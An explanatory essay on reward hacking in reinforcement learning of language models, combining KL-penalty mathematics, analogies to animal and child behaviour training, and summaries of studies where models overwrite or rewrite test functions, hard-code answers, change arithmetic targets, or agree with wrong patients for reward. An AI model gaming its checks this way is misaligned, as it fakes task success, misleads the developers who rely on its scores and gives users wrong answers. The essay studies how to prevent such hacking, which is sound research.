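Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares the current probabilities with the original ones, and a number $\beta$ sets how much it counts. With starting probabilities $\pi^0_H$ and $\pi^0_A$, training then aims to maximize

$$\pi_Hr_H+\pi_Ar_A-\beta\left[\pi_H\log\frac{\pi_H}{\pi^0_H}+\pi_A\log\frac{\pi_A}{\pi^0_A}\right].$$

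Setting the slope to zero gives the best mixture:

$$\log\frac{\pi_H}{\pi_A}=\log\frac{\pi^0_H}{\pi^0_A}+\frac{r_H-r_A}{\beta}$$

The strategy with the higher payoff no longer displaces the other completely, and its final share depends on its starting share. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the general formula for any number of actions with known average payoffs.

Suppose a model initially hacks once for every 99 honest attempts, a hack always earns a reward of 1, and $\beta=0.1$. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the gap in average reward is 0.8. This multiplies the odds of hacking by $e^8$, or about 2,981, so the final ratio is about 30 hacks to 1 honest attempt. If honest attempts always succeed, the gap is zero and the ratio stays at 1 to 99.

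| Honest solve rate | Odds of hacking multiplied by | Final ratio of hacks to honest attempts | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,981 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 40% | 403 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 54% | 99 | about even | 50% |
| 80% | 7.4 | 1 to 13 | 7% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |

Although the hack always succeeds, honest work needs to succeed only a little more than half the time to stay ahead here, because it started with a large lead and the penalty preserves some of that lead.

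With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.001$, a hack that always works would outnumber honest attempts that succeed 99% of the time by about 220 to 1. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate, as an example, that a reward gap of 1 at the same $\beta$ would multiply the odds by $e^{1000}$, a number with more than 430 digits.

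*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents the penalty as a guarantee against collapse, because every strategy keeps some probability. Huang and colleagues prove that the best mixture can come arbitrarily close to a single strategy if the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$. Both are right, but the probability of an honest attempt can be above zero and still so small that no one would see one in practice.

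### Can the model learn which honest attempts will work?

The 97% in the table assumes that an honest attempt may pass or fail and that training can change only how often the model makes one. In practice, the penalty applies to complete outputs, and the formula can treat honest outputs that pass separately from those that fail. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of this version of the formula.

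Out of 100 starting outputs, 1 is a hack, 19.8 are honest and correct, and 79.2 are honest and wrong. The penalized optimum nearly eliminates the wrong answers and leaves hacks and correct answers in their original proportion, because both receive the same reward. The hack rate rises from 1% to only about 5%, and honest attempts almost always succeed.

The two calculations differ in what they assume the model can learn. If it can learn to produce the honest outputs that pass, its solve rate improves and the hack adds little reward. If the problems are too hard for it and it succeeds mostly by luck, it can't tell in advance which attempts will pass, so training can change only how often it makes an honest attempt. Most training probably falls between these cases. Whether a hack takes over would then depend on both how quickly honest attempts improve and how much reward they get at the start.

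Real training may not reach either optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a small $\beta$, models tend to settle on a few valid outputs and lose the variety that the ideal solution would keep. Memorizing one passing output is easier for a model than reproducing the right mixture of many. So even with a penalty, equal rewards don't guarantee that a hack stays at its starting ratio.

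Moya and colleagues add that the penalty limits how far the model moves, whether toward hacks or away from them. They derive a bound on how much the probability of a hack can change. With a 20% solve rate and $\beta=0.1$, the bound is nearly 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1. The bound becomes informative in this example only when $\beta$ is about 0.4 or more. If the starting model already hacks often, a strong penalty also makes the hacking harder to train away.

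### Compared with the matching law

The penalized optimum looks a lot like the generalized matching law. Both give the log of a choice ratio as a payoff term plus a constant, and $1/\beta$ acts like the sensitivity parameter. But the payoff term depends on the ratio of the payoffs in the matching law and on their difference in training.

Suppose that on one problem a hack passes 2% of the time and honest attempts pass 1% of the time. On another, the hack passes 100% of the time and honest attempts pass 50% of the time. The hack passes twice as often in both cases, so the matching law predicts the same preference for it, which is 16 to 1 on ratio schedules with a sensitivity of 0.8. In training with $\beta=0.1$, the hack's advantage multiplies the odds of hacking by 1.1 on the first problem and by 148 on the second. Doubling every reward doesn't change the matching law's prediction, but in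 training it has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

The constants also differ. Bias lasts, and an experimenter estimates it from the choices an animal makes under reinforcement. The model's starting odds come from the text and examples it learned from before this stage of training. Without a penalty, they have a lasting effect only on the speed of learning and on which of several equally good strategies the model ends up using.

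| | Generalized matching on two ratio schedules | Training without a penalty | Optimum with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How payoffs enter | As a ratio | As a difference | As a difference divided by $\beta$ |
| How an earlier preference enters | As a constant bias | As starting odds | As starting odds that the penalty preserves |
| What the better-paid option gets, with no earlier preference | A large share | Eventually everything | A large share |
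| What happens to a 1.5 to 1 preference when pay is equal | It becomes about 7.6 to 1 | It grows while there are failures to replace | It stays at 1.5 to 1 |

The 7.6 in the last row again comes from assuming a sensitivity of 0.8 and treating the preference as bias. It is much less certain than the entry beside it, which follows from the three-score model, though that model greatly simplifies a real network.

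Herrnstein's idea of background reinforcement has a closer counterpart in the average reward, $J$. The push toward a hack is proportional to $r_H-J$, so raising $J$ weakens it even if the hack's own reward stays the same. Easier problems or better honest attempts would therefore slow a hack's growth, much as points for other tasks reduced the defiance of McDowell's patient.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

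Justin tired of his toy, but a reward of 1 still counts as 1 in training however many times the model has received it. GRPO does produce something that resembles satiation. When every output in a group passes, none scores above the average, so the update is zero. But as soon as one output in a group fails, the difference in reward has its full effect again, whereas a child who is bored with a toy stays bored for a while.

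A model has no muscles, so nothing directly corresponds to the sleeves that made hand mouthing harder. A method's difficulty matters in training only if it affects the reward, which it does mainly by lowering the chance of success. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole solution is right about 61% of the time. At 200 steps, this falls to 13%. Paul's long sentence took more effort than a single sign, but a long proof earns less reward on average than a hard-coded answer mainly because more steps can go wrong.

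Length can also affect reward directly, because developers may cut off outputs at a maximum length or deduct reward for each token, the short chunk of text that a model produces at each step. With a deduction of 0.1 per thousand tokens, an honest solution 5,000 tokens longer than a hack would earn 0.5 less even if both passed. The developer can see and remove this deduction, unlike the physical discomfort a child feels when a task is tiring.

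Discovery can also be an obstacle, as it probably was for Gary with his card. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a strategy with zero probability stays at zero because training can strengthen only what the model produces. A strategy that the model uses in 1% of its outputs will appear in about 8% of groups of eight outputs, but one that it uses once in 100,000 outputs will hardly ever appear.

Neither a hack nor an honest method can take over if the model never tries it, however high its reward would be. The remedy for an untried honest method resembles what a therapist does for a child like Gary. Huang and colleagues described different solution methods in the training prompts so that the model would try each one, and added a term to the training that kept any one method from crowding out the rest.

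Delaying the break was enough to make Mary's request fail, but a model's update is the same whether the grader takes a second or an hour, because training waits for the score. Delay does matter if the developer discounts rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives. With a factor of 0.999 per token, a reward that comes after 1,000 tokens keeps 37% of its value. This discounting is exponential, so it doesn't produce the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting predicts.

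Even without a discount, the credit assignment problem, working out which part of an output earned the reward, is harder when the output is long. GRPO applies a single score to the whole output, so if a proof succeeds because of one good step, the useless steps around it get the same credit. The useless steps average out over many outputs, but a short hack has fewer useless steps.

### Lessons from animal training

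Animal trainers deal with credit assignment by making a sound at the exact moment of the right action, such as a dog trainer's click before the treat. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years, suggests an equivalent for language models, in which people mark the point where a chain of reasoning starts to go right or wrong. This might help with reward hacking in particular, because the decision to hack may take up only a line or two of a long output that is otherwise fine.

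The essay contains six such ideas, including starting early in training, varying the circumstances so that good behavior carries over to new ones, and continuing to reinforce it so that it doesn't fade. The last idea applies differently to animals and models, because a puppy that nobody corrects at home keeps learning and may start jumping on visitors again, while a released model whose parameters stay fixed learns nothing from going unrewarded. The essay's author revised several suggestions after finding out that released models usually have fixed parameters.

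All six are suggestions, not results, and they concern how to deliver feedback more than how much to reward two competing behaviors. But one fits the mathematics above quite well. The author proposes that after a bad output, the trainer should pick a better one from the ten or so alternatives the model was already most likely to produce. An animal trainer would do this because a behavior the animal nearly performs is easier to teach. In the two-strategy model, an alternative that starts at 10% gains on its rival about 90 times as fast at first as one that starts at 0.1%, if both have the same advantage in reward.

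## How often honest work pays during training

If the two-strategy model is right, a developer who can't close a loophole can still slow a hack by making honest attempts succeed more often. Two research groups tested this on models learning to write code. They left the hack available and changed how much reward honest answers earned. In both studies, when honest answers earned more, hacking took over later or sometimes not at all.

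### Failed hacks, honest attempts, successful hacks

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though nobody told them to. A program that replaced that function with one that always passed got all 3.5 points without solving the problem.

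Both models date from late 2024, before developers routinely used this kind of reinforcement learning. Wu and Tang chose them so that any hacking would come from their own training and not from an earlier round.

On medium and hard problems, training went through three phases. A step here is one round of training.

- **Steps 0 to 10.** Many outputs rewrote the tests from the very first step, but most of these earned little. The replacement tests were still real checks, and the model's own program failed them.
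- **Steps 10 to 25.** Rewriting became less common and honest attempts took its place, though few of them succeeded.
- **From about step 25.** Rewriting came back in a form that worked. The new function printed some results and checked nothing.

Both models showed this pattern in all five runs, each with a different random seed. After 200 steps, Phi hacked 99.9% of the test problems and Llama 78.9%. When Wu and Tang then closed the loophole, Phi solved only 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for copies that had never had access to the tests.

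Wu and Tang describe a model that retreats from hacking and then returns to it, but differences in reward are enough to explain the sequence if two kinds of test rewriting are counted as separate hacks. In the first, the rewritten tests contain real checks and earn reward only when the program passes them, so this hack may be no easier than an honest solution. In the second, the rewritten tests only print, which always earns reward. Honest attempts displaced the first hack, and then the second, which was rare at the start, overtook both. The return of test rewriting looks a little like resurgence, but the response that returned was different from the one that had declined.

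Wu and Tang also suggest that the models learned what a passing output looks like during the honest phase, and that this helped them reach the better hack. That's possible, but the same delay would appear if the printing version started at a low rate and took 25 steps to grow.

They then made honest reward easier to get by training on easy and medium problems. Phi kept solving problems honestly and never reached the third phase. Llama solved fewer of them and still reached it.

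Their other experiment capped how many correct answers could contribute to each update. Each step produced 256 outputs, and the cap was 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10, depending on the run. At the lowest cap, no more than 4% of the outputs could reinforce honest work. The lower the cap, the shorter the honest phase and the sooner successful hacking took over. This happened in both models, including Phi, which had stayed honest on the easier problems without a cap.

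In DRA terms, the cap is an omission error made while the problem response is still reinforced. Glover's early results suggested that omission errors do harm in this situation.

### Ten runs at each level of difficulty

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a similar difficulty test with more repetition. They trained Qwen3-4B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, on 992 LeetCode problems for 400 steps. The reward was again 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling.

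Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model's program defined a function with that name, its version replaced the real one. Some of the versions the model wrote did nothing. Others checked only the simplest examples from the problem statement, or counted the program's own wrong answers as correct.

The researchers compared three equal-sized sets of problems. The model's starting solve rate was 20% on the hard set, 38% on the medium set and 49% on the easy set. They ran training ten times on each set, with the problems in a different order each time, and counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers.

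With no monitor to detect hacks, all ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy set. Models trained on the easy set solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems.

The split of ten to six is weaker evidence than the percentages make it seem, because a split at least that uneven would turn up about 9% of the time if difficulty made no difference. The statistical evidence for the delay is stronger, and Wong and colleagues saw the same trends in runs where a monitor penalized suspected hacks. The effect is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

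To check whether the easy set had only delayed hacking past step 400, the researchers continued all ten easy runs to step 800. How often each model hacked barely changed, which is good evidence against mere delay. However, the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which normally brings it close to zero by the end of a run. If the rate was very low during the extra 400 steps, the models could have changed little whatever the payoffs were.

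The two-strategy model doesn't fully explain the four honest runs, because in that model any hack that earns more reward than honest work eventually takes over. One possible reason they stayed honest is that a 400-step run draws only about 100,000 outputs, so a rare enough hack may come up once or never. Another is that the trained model got better at the problems it could solve, since GRPO makes no update on a problem when every output passes.

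Partial credit didn't protect the model in the same way. In another experiment, Wong and colleagues rewarded programs in proportion to the tests they passed, which raised the average reward and so reduced the advantage of the first 50 hacks. Hacking spread slightly later, though the difference could be chance, and ended up about as common as before. A program that passes half its tests still gets a much smaller reward for correctness than a hack does, and partial credit doesn't make the program correct.

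### Was it the difficulty or the payoff?

Easier problems let honest work earn rewards more often, but they may also make a model less likely to hack even before training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five finished models, with no further training, on Wordle and two other puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with two kinds of hack available. Most of the models hacked more as the puzzles got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. So Qwen3-4B may have produced fewer hacks on easy problems from the start, which would delay hacking even if the rewards had no further effect.

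Wong and colleagues excluded from the hard set every problem that the model solved in all 16 attempts, and built the easy set from the 992 easiest problems available. On a problem the model always solves, a hack can't earn more than an honest attempt. This is still an effect of payoff, but the easy set contained many problems where the hack had no advantage at all, as well as having a higher average reward for honest attempts.

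By the two-strategy formula, if honest attempts failed 51% of the time instead of 80%, the early growth of a hack that always works would slow by a little over a third. The exact failure rates are uncertain, though, because the researchers' threshold for a collapsed run is half the starting solve rate, or about 6%. That implies a starting rate nearer 12% than 20%.

Their definition of a hacking run also slightly favors the easy set. A run in which 30% of outputs are hacks counts as hacking if 20% are correct, but not if 50% are. Hacking usually went on to dominate once it began rising quickly, so the definition probably changes the number of hacking runs very little, but it could account for part of the 70-step delay.

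Wu and Tang's cap avoids these issues because it changed only how many correct answers counted and left the problems and tests the same. Hacking still came sooner as the cap fell. This is the best evidence here that the amount of reward available for honest work itself affects hacking.

The cap weakens the push toward honest attempts now. It also slows the model's progress at solving problems, because fewer correct answers reinforce the methods that produced them, so the model will have a lower solve rate later, when the hack has become common enough to compete with honest attempts. These two effects are hard to separate.

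### A race between improving and being crowded out

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a way to separate the two effects. In their main task, a model received a set of facts and rules and had to decide whether a given conclusion followed from them. A "yes" without a valid proof earned a fixed reward $b$, even if it was wrong. A "no" earned a larger reward $r$, but only if the model also listed everything that did follow and a checker accepted the list.

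When the true answer was no, saying yes was a bluff that always paid. The honest answer paid with probability $p$, the model's rate of producing valid lists. Honest answers therefore earn more on average when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b}>1.$$

This is the earlier comparison between $r_A$ and $r_H$, with $pr$ as the average reward for honesty and $b$ as the reward for the hack. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it in seven conditions, including two with models that looked for bugs in code and one with a model that could answer "I don't know" to school mathematics problems. No run that started with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as 20% or fewer honest answers.

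Below 1, the formula predicts that bluffing should win, but some runs recovered. To find out why, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded an honest "no" at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but getting better at making lists increased the model's reward only under the checker.

In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine runs with a checker ended at least 60% honest. Since the starting reward was the same, the difference must come from the checker's reward for improvement.

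In four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers first fell to between 6% and 48%, as the formula predicts. Meanwhile, the success rate of honest attempts rose from 77% to about 86%, which lifted the ratio to about 1.06, and the share of honest answers recovered to between 68% and 85%. An honest strategy that at first earns less reward than the hack can evidently still become the more common one if it improves before the hack displaces it.

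Near the threshold, the outcome depends heavily on chance. At a ratio of 0.93, only one of two runs recovered, though the two had looked alike for the first 30 steps. The one that recovered had fallen further at first. Chance may also have contributed to the difference Wu and Tang found between Phi and Llama on the easier problems. Phi may have stayed honest because it was learning faster, but two models are too few to show that.

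Bottman and Oblomkov also predicted the outcome of a harder version of the task, at a ratio of 0.92, before running it. From runs at other ratios, they calculated that each run with a checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and none of the three did. Those runs ended at 20% to 47% honest, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less, so the checker helped but was not enough, as they had predicted.

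This suggests rewarding honest work generously at first and reducing the reward later. On the harder version, the researchers first rewarded the model only for verified answers, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. When they then switched to the terms under which no run had recovered, the model stayed at least 67% honest for 160 steps in all three runs. But all three runs started from the same first phase of training, so they are weaker evidence than three separate attempts would be. Kelley and colleagues also waited until Roger had learned to clap before reinforcing his clapping less often.

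Honest work can also be rewarded too heavily. In the code task, a model received $r$ for finding a bug and $b$ for calling a program correct. At $r/b = 3$, the reward for finding bugs led the two models to label roughly half of the correct programs as buggy.

These experiments leave out the time a model needs to discover a hack, which matters for most reward hacks. From the first training step, the model can say "yes" without a proof. In Wong's setup, the model first had to produce a function with the right name and the right flaw. When a hack takes time to find, honest work has longer to improve before the hack appears, and it improves more in that time if the problems are easy.

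### How rare hacks grow

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that offers AI training services, measures how a hack's starting frequency affects its growth. The researchers asked a one-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. The words they chose ranged from common to very rare in such stories.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of them did |
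|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (48% at step 100) |

Even "Tuesday", which fits badly in an ancient forest, was on its way to taking over. But starting at a low frequency delayed the hacks less than the two-strategy formula predicts. Under that formula, a hack that starts at one-fifth the frequency should take more than four times as long to reach half of the outputs. "Midnight" took only 1.6 times as long as "forgotten", and "copper" took 2.5 times as long as "midnight". A developer who relies on a hack being rare may have less time than the formula suggests.

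Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the honest task and got a result that seems to contradict Wong and colleagues. The model had to follow writing rules, such as using no commas, while the word "silver" secretly earned extra reward. Half of the outputs contained "silver" by step 38 when honest reward required meeting every rule, which the model almost never managed. Reaching that share also took only 47 steps when the honest task was a single rule that the model already followed every time. It took longest, 77 steps, when the model met most of seven rules and could still improve.

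So a very easy task sped up this hack, whereas Wong's easy problems held back test overwriting. The word "silver" adds reward even to an output that follows every rule, and once the model follows every rule, only the word separates one output's score from another's. A correct LeetCode program already has full marks, so overwriting the tests adds nothing to it. Making honest work easier should therefore help against a hack that replaces the work, but may not help against one that can be added to it.

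### Predicting the onset

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, show that how often a model hacks before training isn't enough to forecast the onset of hacking. They collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, most of them with the same loophole that Wong and colleagues used, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start reached that point later than models that hacked less.

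Their alternative is a simulator that tracks the model's behavior rather than its parameters. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other output. At each step, it samples outputs from these probabilities, weights each output by how its reward compares with the rewards of other outputs for the same problem, and adjusts the probabilities for all the problems. They fit the size of these adjustments to real runs, including how much a hack on one problem raises the probability of hacks on others.

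Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. The typical prediction was off by 11.3%. Using five real runs of a plan to predict the next five gave a larger error, 23.5%, because onset varies so much from run to run.

The 11.3% average error makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is. On one plan, with a lower learning rate, both the simulator and the real runs had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never reached half of the outputs before training ended. Without that plan, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still much lower than the real runs' error.

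Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems. Real training with these orderings took nearly twice as long to reach the onset as training with four standard ones, and correct answers before the onset were slightly more common.

One of the standard orderings put the easiest problems first, as developers often do, and hacking took over earlier than it did with many of the other orderings. This fits Wong's results if hacking depends on how well honest work is being rewarded at the time. Easy problems protect against hacking only while the model is training on them. Putting them first leaves the hard problems together at the end, when few honest answers succeed and a hack the model has already found has little competition.

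Sampling more outputs per problem also made hacking start earlier, presumably because a rare hack then turns up sooner. A model needs many attempts to find a correct answer to a hard problem, but those attempts also help it find the hack.

How often a hack occurs may matter less than whether one version of it works on every problem. In a second loophole that Deng and colleagues studied, the grader accepted programs that passed only the examples shown in the prompt. Most of the wrong programs it accepted were ordinary buggy ones. Blatant hard-coding of the answers was much rarer, yet it came to dominate. This fits Zhang's result, in which ordinary buggy programs didn't spread either.

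*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) supports this more directly. Hacking rose with the number of problems on which the same hack worked, and the effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model. So every problem reinforces a hack that works everywhere, while a correct answer to one problem may do little to help the model solve the next. If each honest success teaches the model something different, an honest solve rate of 49% could do less to displace hacking than one would expect.

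The onset of reward hacking also depends on how it is defined. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that another model grades against a list of criteria. It requires that, at the same training step, the reward has diverged from a cleaner measure of quality and the shortcut has become common among high-scoring outputs. The onset by this definition differed substantially between kinds of grading bias, so a forecast that works when models overwrite tests may not work when a grader favors flattery.

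### Would it hold for larger models?

All of these training experiments used small models. Wu and Tang repeated their basic setup with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, which hacked 79% and 75% of the test problems. They didn't vary the difficulty for these models. Bottman and Oblomkov's models had at most 3.8 billion parameters.

Model families also differ in how readily they learn to hack. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models were harder than expected to turn into hackers through reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise found large differences between families after identical training. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a hack over from one problem to another. That would fit Wong and colleagues' finding that a single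 hack spread easily in a Qwen 3 model when it worked on every problem.

A more capable model should solve more problems honestly, which by the reasoning above should help protect it from learning to reward hack. *SpecBench* (2026) offers some support from coding agents that were already trained. It compares each agent's score on the tests available during the work with its score on hidden tests, and uses the gap as a measure of reward hacking. All the agents did about equally well on the available tests, but the more capable ones had smaller gaps.

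The gap also grew with task size. It never exceeded 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 on some tasks over 25,000 lines. Part of the gap may come from ordinary bugs that the available tests missed. These agents also weren't being trained at the time, so the result doesn't show how hacking spreads.

It does suggest that difficulty matters relative to the particular model's ability. The easy set that kept four of Wong's ten runs honest would be trivial for a stronger model, but developers usually give stronger models harder problems. If the stronger model's honest solve rate then falls back to 20%, its greater ability alone gives little reason to expect it to favor honest work over reward hacking.

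## What the hack pays and what it costs to find

A developer can also leave the problems unchanged and reduce the reward for the hack. This is the training equivalent of DRA without extinction, because the hack still earns something but an honest solution earns more. *Countdown-Code* tests the idea with an arithmetic game in which a model must reach a target by combining given numbers, using each exactly once. If the numbers are 6, 10, 83 and 96 and the target is 57, one solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10.

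The model gets two files, one with the problem and one with the code that tests its answer, and returns its own version of both. It earns a reward of 1 if the test passes. It can pass by finding a correct expression, by rewriting the test so that everything passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers also checked every answer against the original problem, so they knew how often the model had solved it.

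### Fewer than 200 bad examples

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate answers from a stronger one. The researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and those answers passed too. These hacks made up about 1.2% of the final examples, or fewer than 190.

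The researchers tried eight small models. Without the examples, only two learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and the other six got better at the game. The examples changed this for some of the six. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B still hardly hacked right after imitating them, but their hack rates rose to between 80% and 90% during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples and kept solving problems honestly.

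As the two Qwen models hacked more, they solved fewer problems. In one answer to the problem above, Qwen2.5-7B tries a few combinations, concludes that none works and rewrites the test. By the end of training, it was hacking 96% of problems. Yet the same model learned to solve about 78% of them when the researchers took the hacks out of the examples, so it was hacking many problems that it could have learned to solve.

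To test whether the share of hacks matters, the researchers made sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80% on all three sets, and got there sooner with larger shares, as the two-strategy model predicts. Qwen2.5-3B fits the prediction less well, since its hack rate leveled off at about 19% with the smallest share and roughly 50% with the larger ones.

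The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked more on the 5% set, which contained only 100 hacks, than on the original set, which contained nearly 190 and where it stayed below 20% hacking. However, the 5% set also had far fewer honest examples, so the model had less practice at the game and its honest attempts would earn reward less often.

Honest examples may have made Qwen2.5-3B hack less. It was one of the two models that learned to hack without any examples, reaching a hack rate of about 60%. After it imitated a set of examples that were 95% honest and 5% hacks, it hacked a third as often. The most likely reason is that the honest examples taught it to solve more problems.

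The examples also influenced which hack a model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, when it learned to hack by itself, always changed the target. For the problem above, it wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 and changed the target to 175. It kept using the hack it had happened to find, even though this takes more work than rewriting the test, because the model still has to produce a valid expression and calculate its value.

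### Making the hack worth less

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B again on the original examples, including the hacks, but reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. This only required checking whether the model had changed something it shouldn't have, which a simple file comparison can show. All three reductions brought the hack rate below 20%, and larger reductions worked better. The share of problems the model solved recovered and kept rising.

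Even the smallest reduction was enough, although it made an honest solution worth only a third more than a hack. Most of Athens and Vollmer's children needed a much larger advantage before they switched. But the children had used aggression successfully for a long time, whereas the model was hardly hacking when the reduced rewards began. So its result is better evidence that a modest difference can keep a hack from taking over than that it can displace an established hack.

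One might expect a hack worth 0.75 to do better than it did, since it always works and honest attempts sometimes fail. The answer may be that the model doesn't have to choose before it starts. It can try to solve the problem and hack only if it gets stuck. Suppose it can solve 78% of problems and can tell when it has failed, which is easy in arithmetic. Its average reward is then:

| Reward for a hack | Always hack | Never hack | Try first, hack if stuck |
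|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

When a hack earns full reward, the model gains nothing by trying to solve the problem first. Once the hack earns less, the best strategy is to try to solve the problem and hack only if that fails, so hacking should persist mainly on the 22% of problems the model can't solve. A hack rate just under 20% and a rising solve rate fit this prediction, but a slow decline in hacking would look similar.

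The size of the reduction in a hack's reward matters most on hard problems. GRPO strengthens an output if it earns more than its group's average. Consider a group of eight with two correct answers earning 1, two hacks, and four failures earning 0. If a hack earns 0.75, the group average is 0.44, so training still strengthens hacking. It also does so at 0.5, where the average is 0.38. At 0.25, a hack falls below the average of 0.31, so training weakens hacking. But if the group has six correct answers and two hacks, a hack is below average at all three values, and the push against hacking is equally strong at each because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

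Developers call such a reduction a penalty, but in GRPO there is no difference between a smaller reward and a punishment. Subtracting 0.25 from the reward for every hack has the same effect as adding 0.25 to the reward for every other output, including failures, because only differences in reward within a group matter.

The penalties also reduced hacking on tasks that the model hadn't trained on. The researchers gave it standard programming problems from a collection called HumanEval and let it see up to three of the tests for each. Another model looked for solutions that merely contained the answers to those tests. These hacks made up 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests when the model had trained without a penalty, and 15% when it had trained with the largest one. On harder LeetCode problems, the share fell from 14% to 3%.

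Here the model hacked by copying answers instead of rewriting a test, so the penalty seems to have weakened something more general than one trick. But it didn't undo all the damage, since only 3% of the model's passing HumanEval solutions were hacks before any of this training.

The researchers also told the model not to alter the test. This reduced hacking faster than the penalties did, but the rate of correct solutions fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled at about 40% with the milder one. It isn't clear why a warning would make the model worse at arithmetic. But a treatment can fail even when the hack rate is low, just as it can when a child becomes less aggressive but hasn't started making requests.

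### Removing the examples beforehand

Filtering the hacks out of the examples before training worked best. Qwen2.5-7B then hardly hacked at all, and its solve rate of 78% was the highest of any condition. A hack would still have earned full reward, but the model couldn't be rewarded for hacks it never tried.

A developer who filters the examples has to check only once whether each one really solves the problem, while a penalty requires a way to spot hacks throughout training. But filtering leaves the loophole and its reward in place, so it can't help if the model discovers the hack by itself, as two of the eight models did. A developer who suspects that a model will find the loophole anyway has good reason to use both methods.

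### A detector that makes mistakes

Hacks are usually harder to recognize than a changed file. Wong and colleagues worked out how an imperfect detector changes the payoffs in their coding task, where a model could overwrite the function that tested its program. They simulated a 90% accurate detector by reversing a random 10% of the correct labels.

A program that passed its tests earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for compiling, and the detector took away 3 points whenever it flagged a hack. It caught 90% of hacks, so a hack earned on average

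$$3.5-0.9\times3=0.8.$$

Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time at the stage when hacking usually took off, and the detector wrongly flagged 10% of them. If they all compiled, they earned

$$0.35\times3+0.5-0.1\times3=1.25.$$

Without the detector, a hack would earn 3.5 and an honest attempt about 1.55. The detector makes honest attempts earn more than hacks, even though it misses one hack in ten and penalizes some honest work.

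The same arithmetic gives a simple rule. If the detector is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and honest attempts have a solve rate of $s$, honest work pays better when

$$s>2\varepsilon.$$

A detector is good enough if the share of problems the model solves is more than twice the detector's error rate. If the detector is wrong 10% of the time, the model must solve more than 20% of problems, and if it is wrong 30% of the time, more than 60%. The factor of 2 assumes that the penalty equals the reward for passing, so a different penalty would change the threshold.

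The rule also applies to the clicking experiments on treatment integrity. An alternative click always counted as correct, which corresponds to a solve rate of 100%, so DRA should fail once the errors exceed 50%. This fits the results for both kinds of error together. If a model solves only a third of its problems, the detector must be much more accurate than it had to be for those students.

The calculation is a best case because the simulated errors were random. Real detectors that were at least as accurate before training suppressed hacking less effectively. Models that lose reward for hacking may learn to avoid detection, which restores the hack's payoff.

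### Half the reward for agreeing with a patient

In another of Wong and colleagues' experiments, a model learned a hack that earned only half as much as a correct answer. The model answered medical questions that each ended with the patient suggesting an explanation, which was right half the time. An answer earned 1 if it was consistent with a doctor's, and 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient. Training made the model more likely to agree with patients who were wrong.

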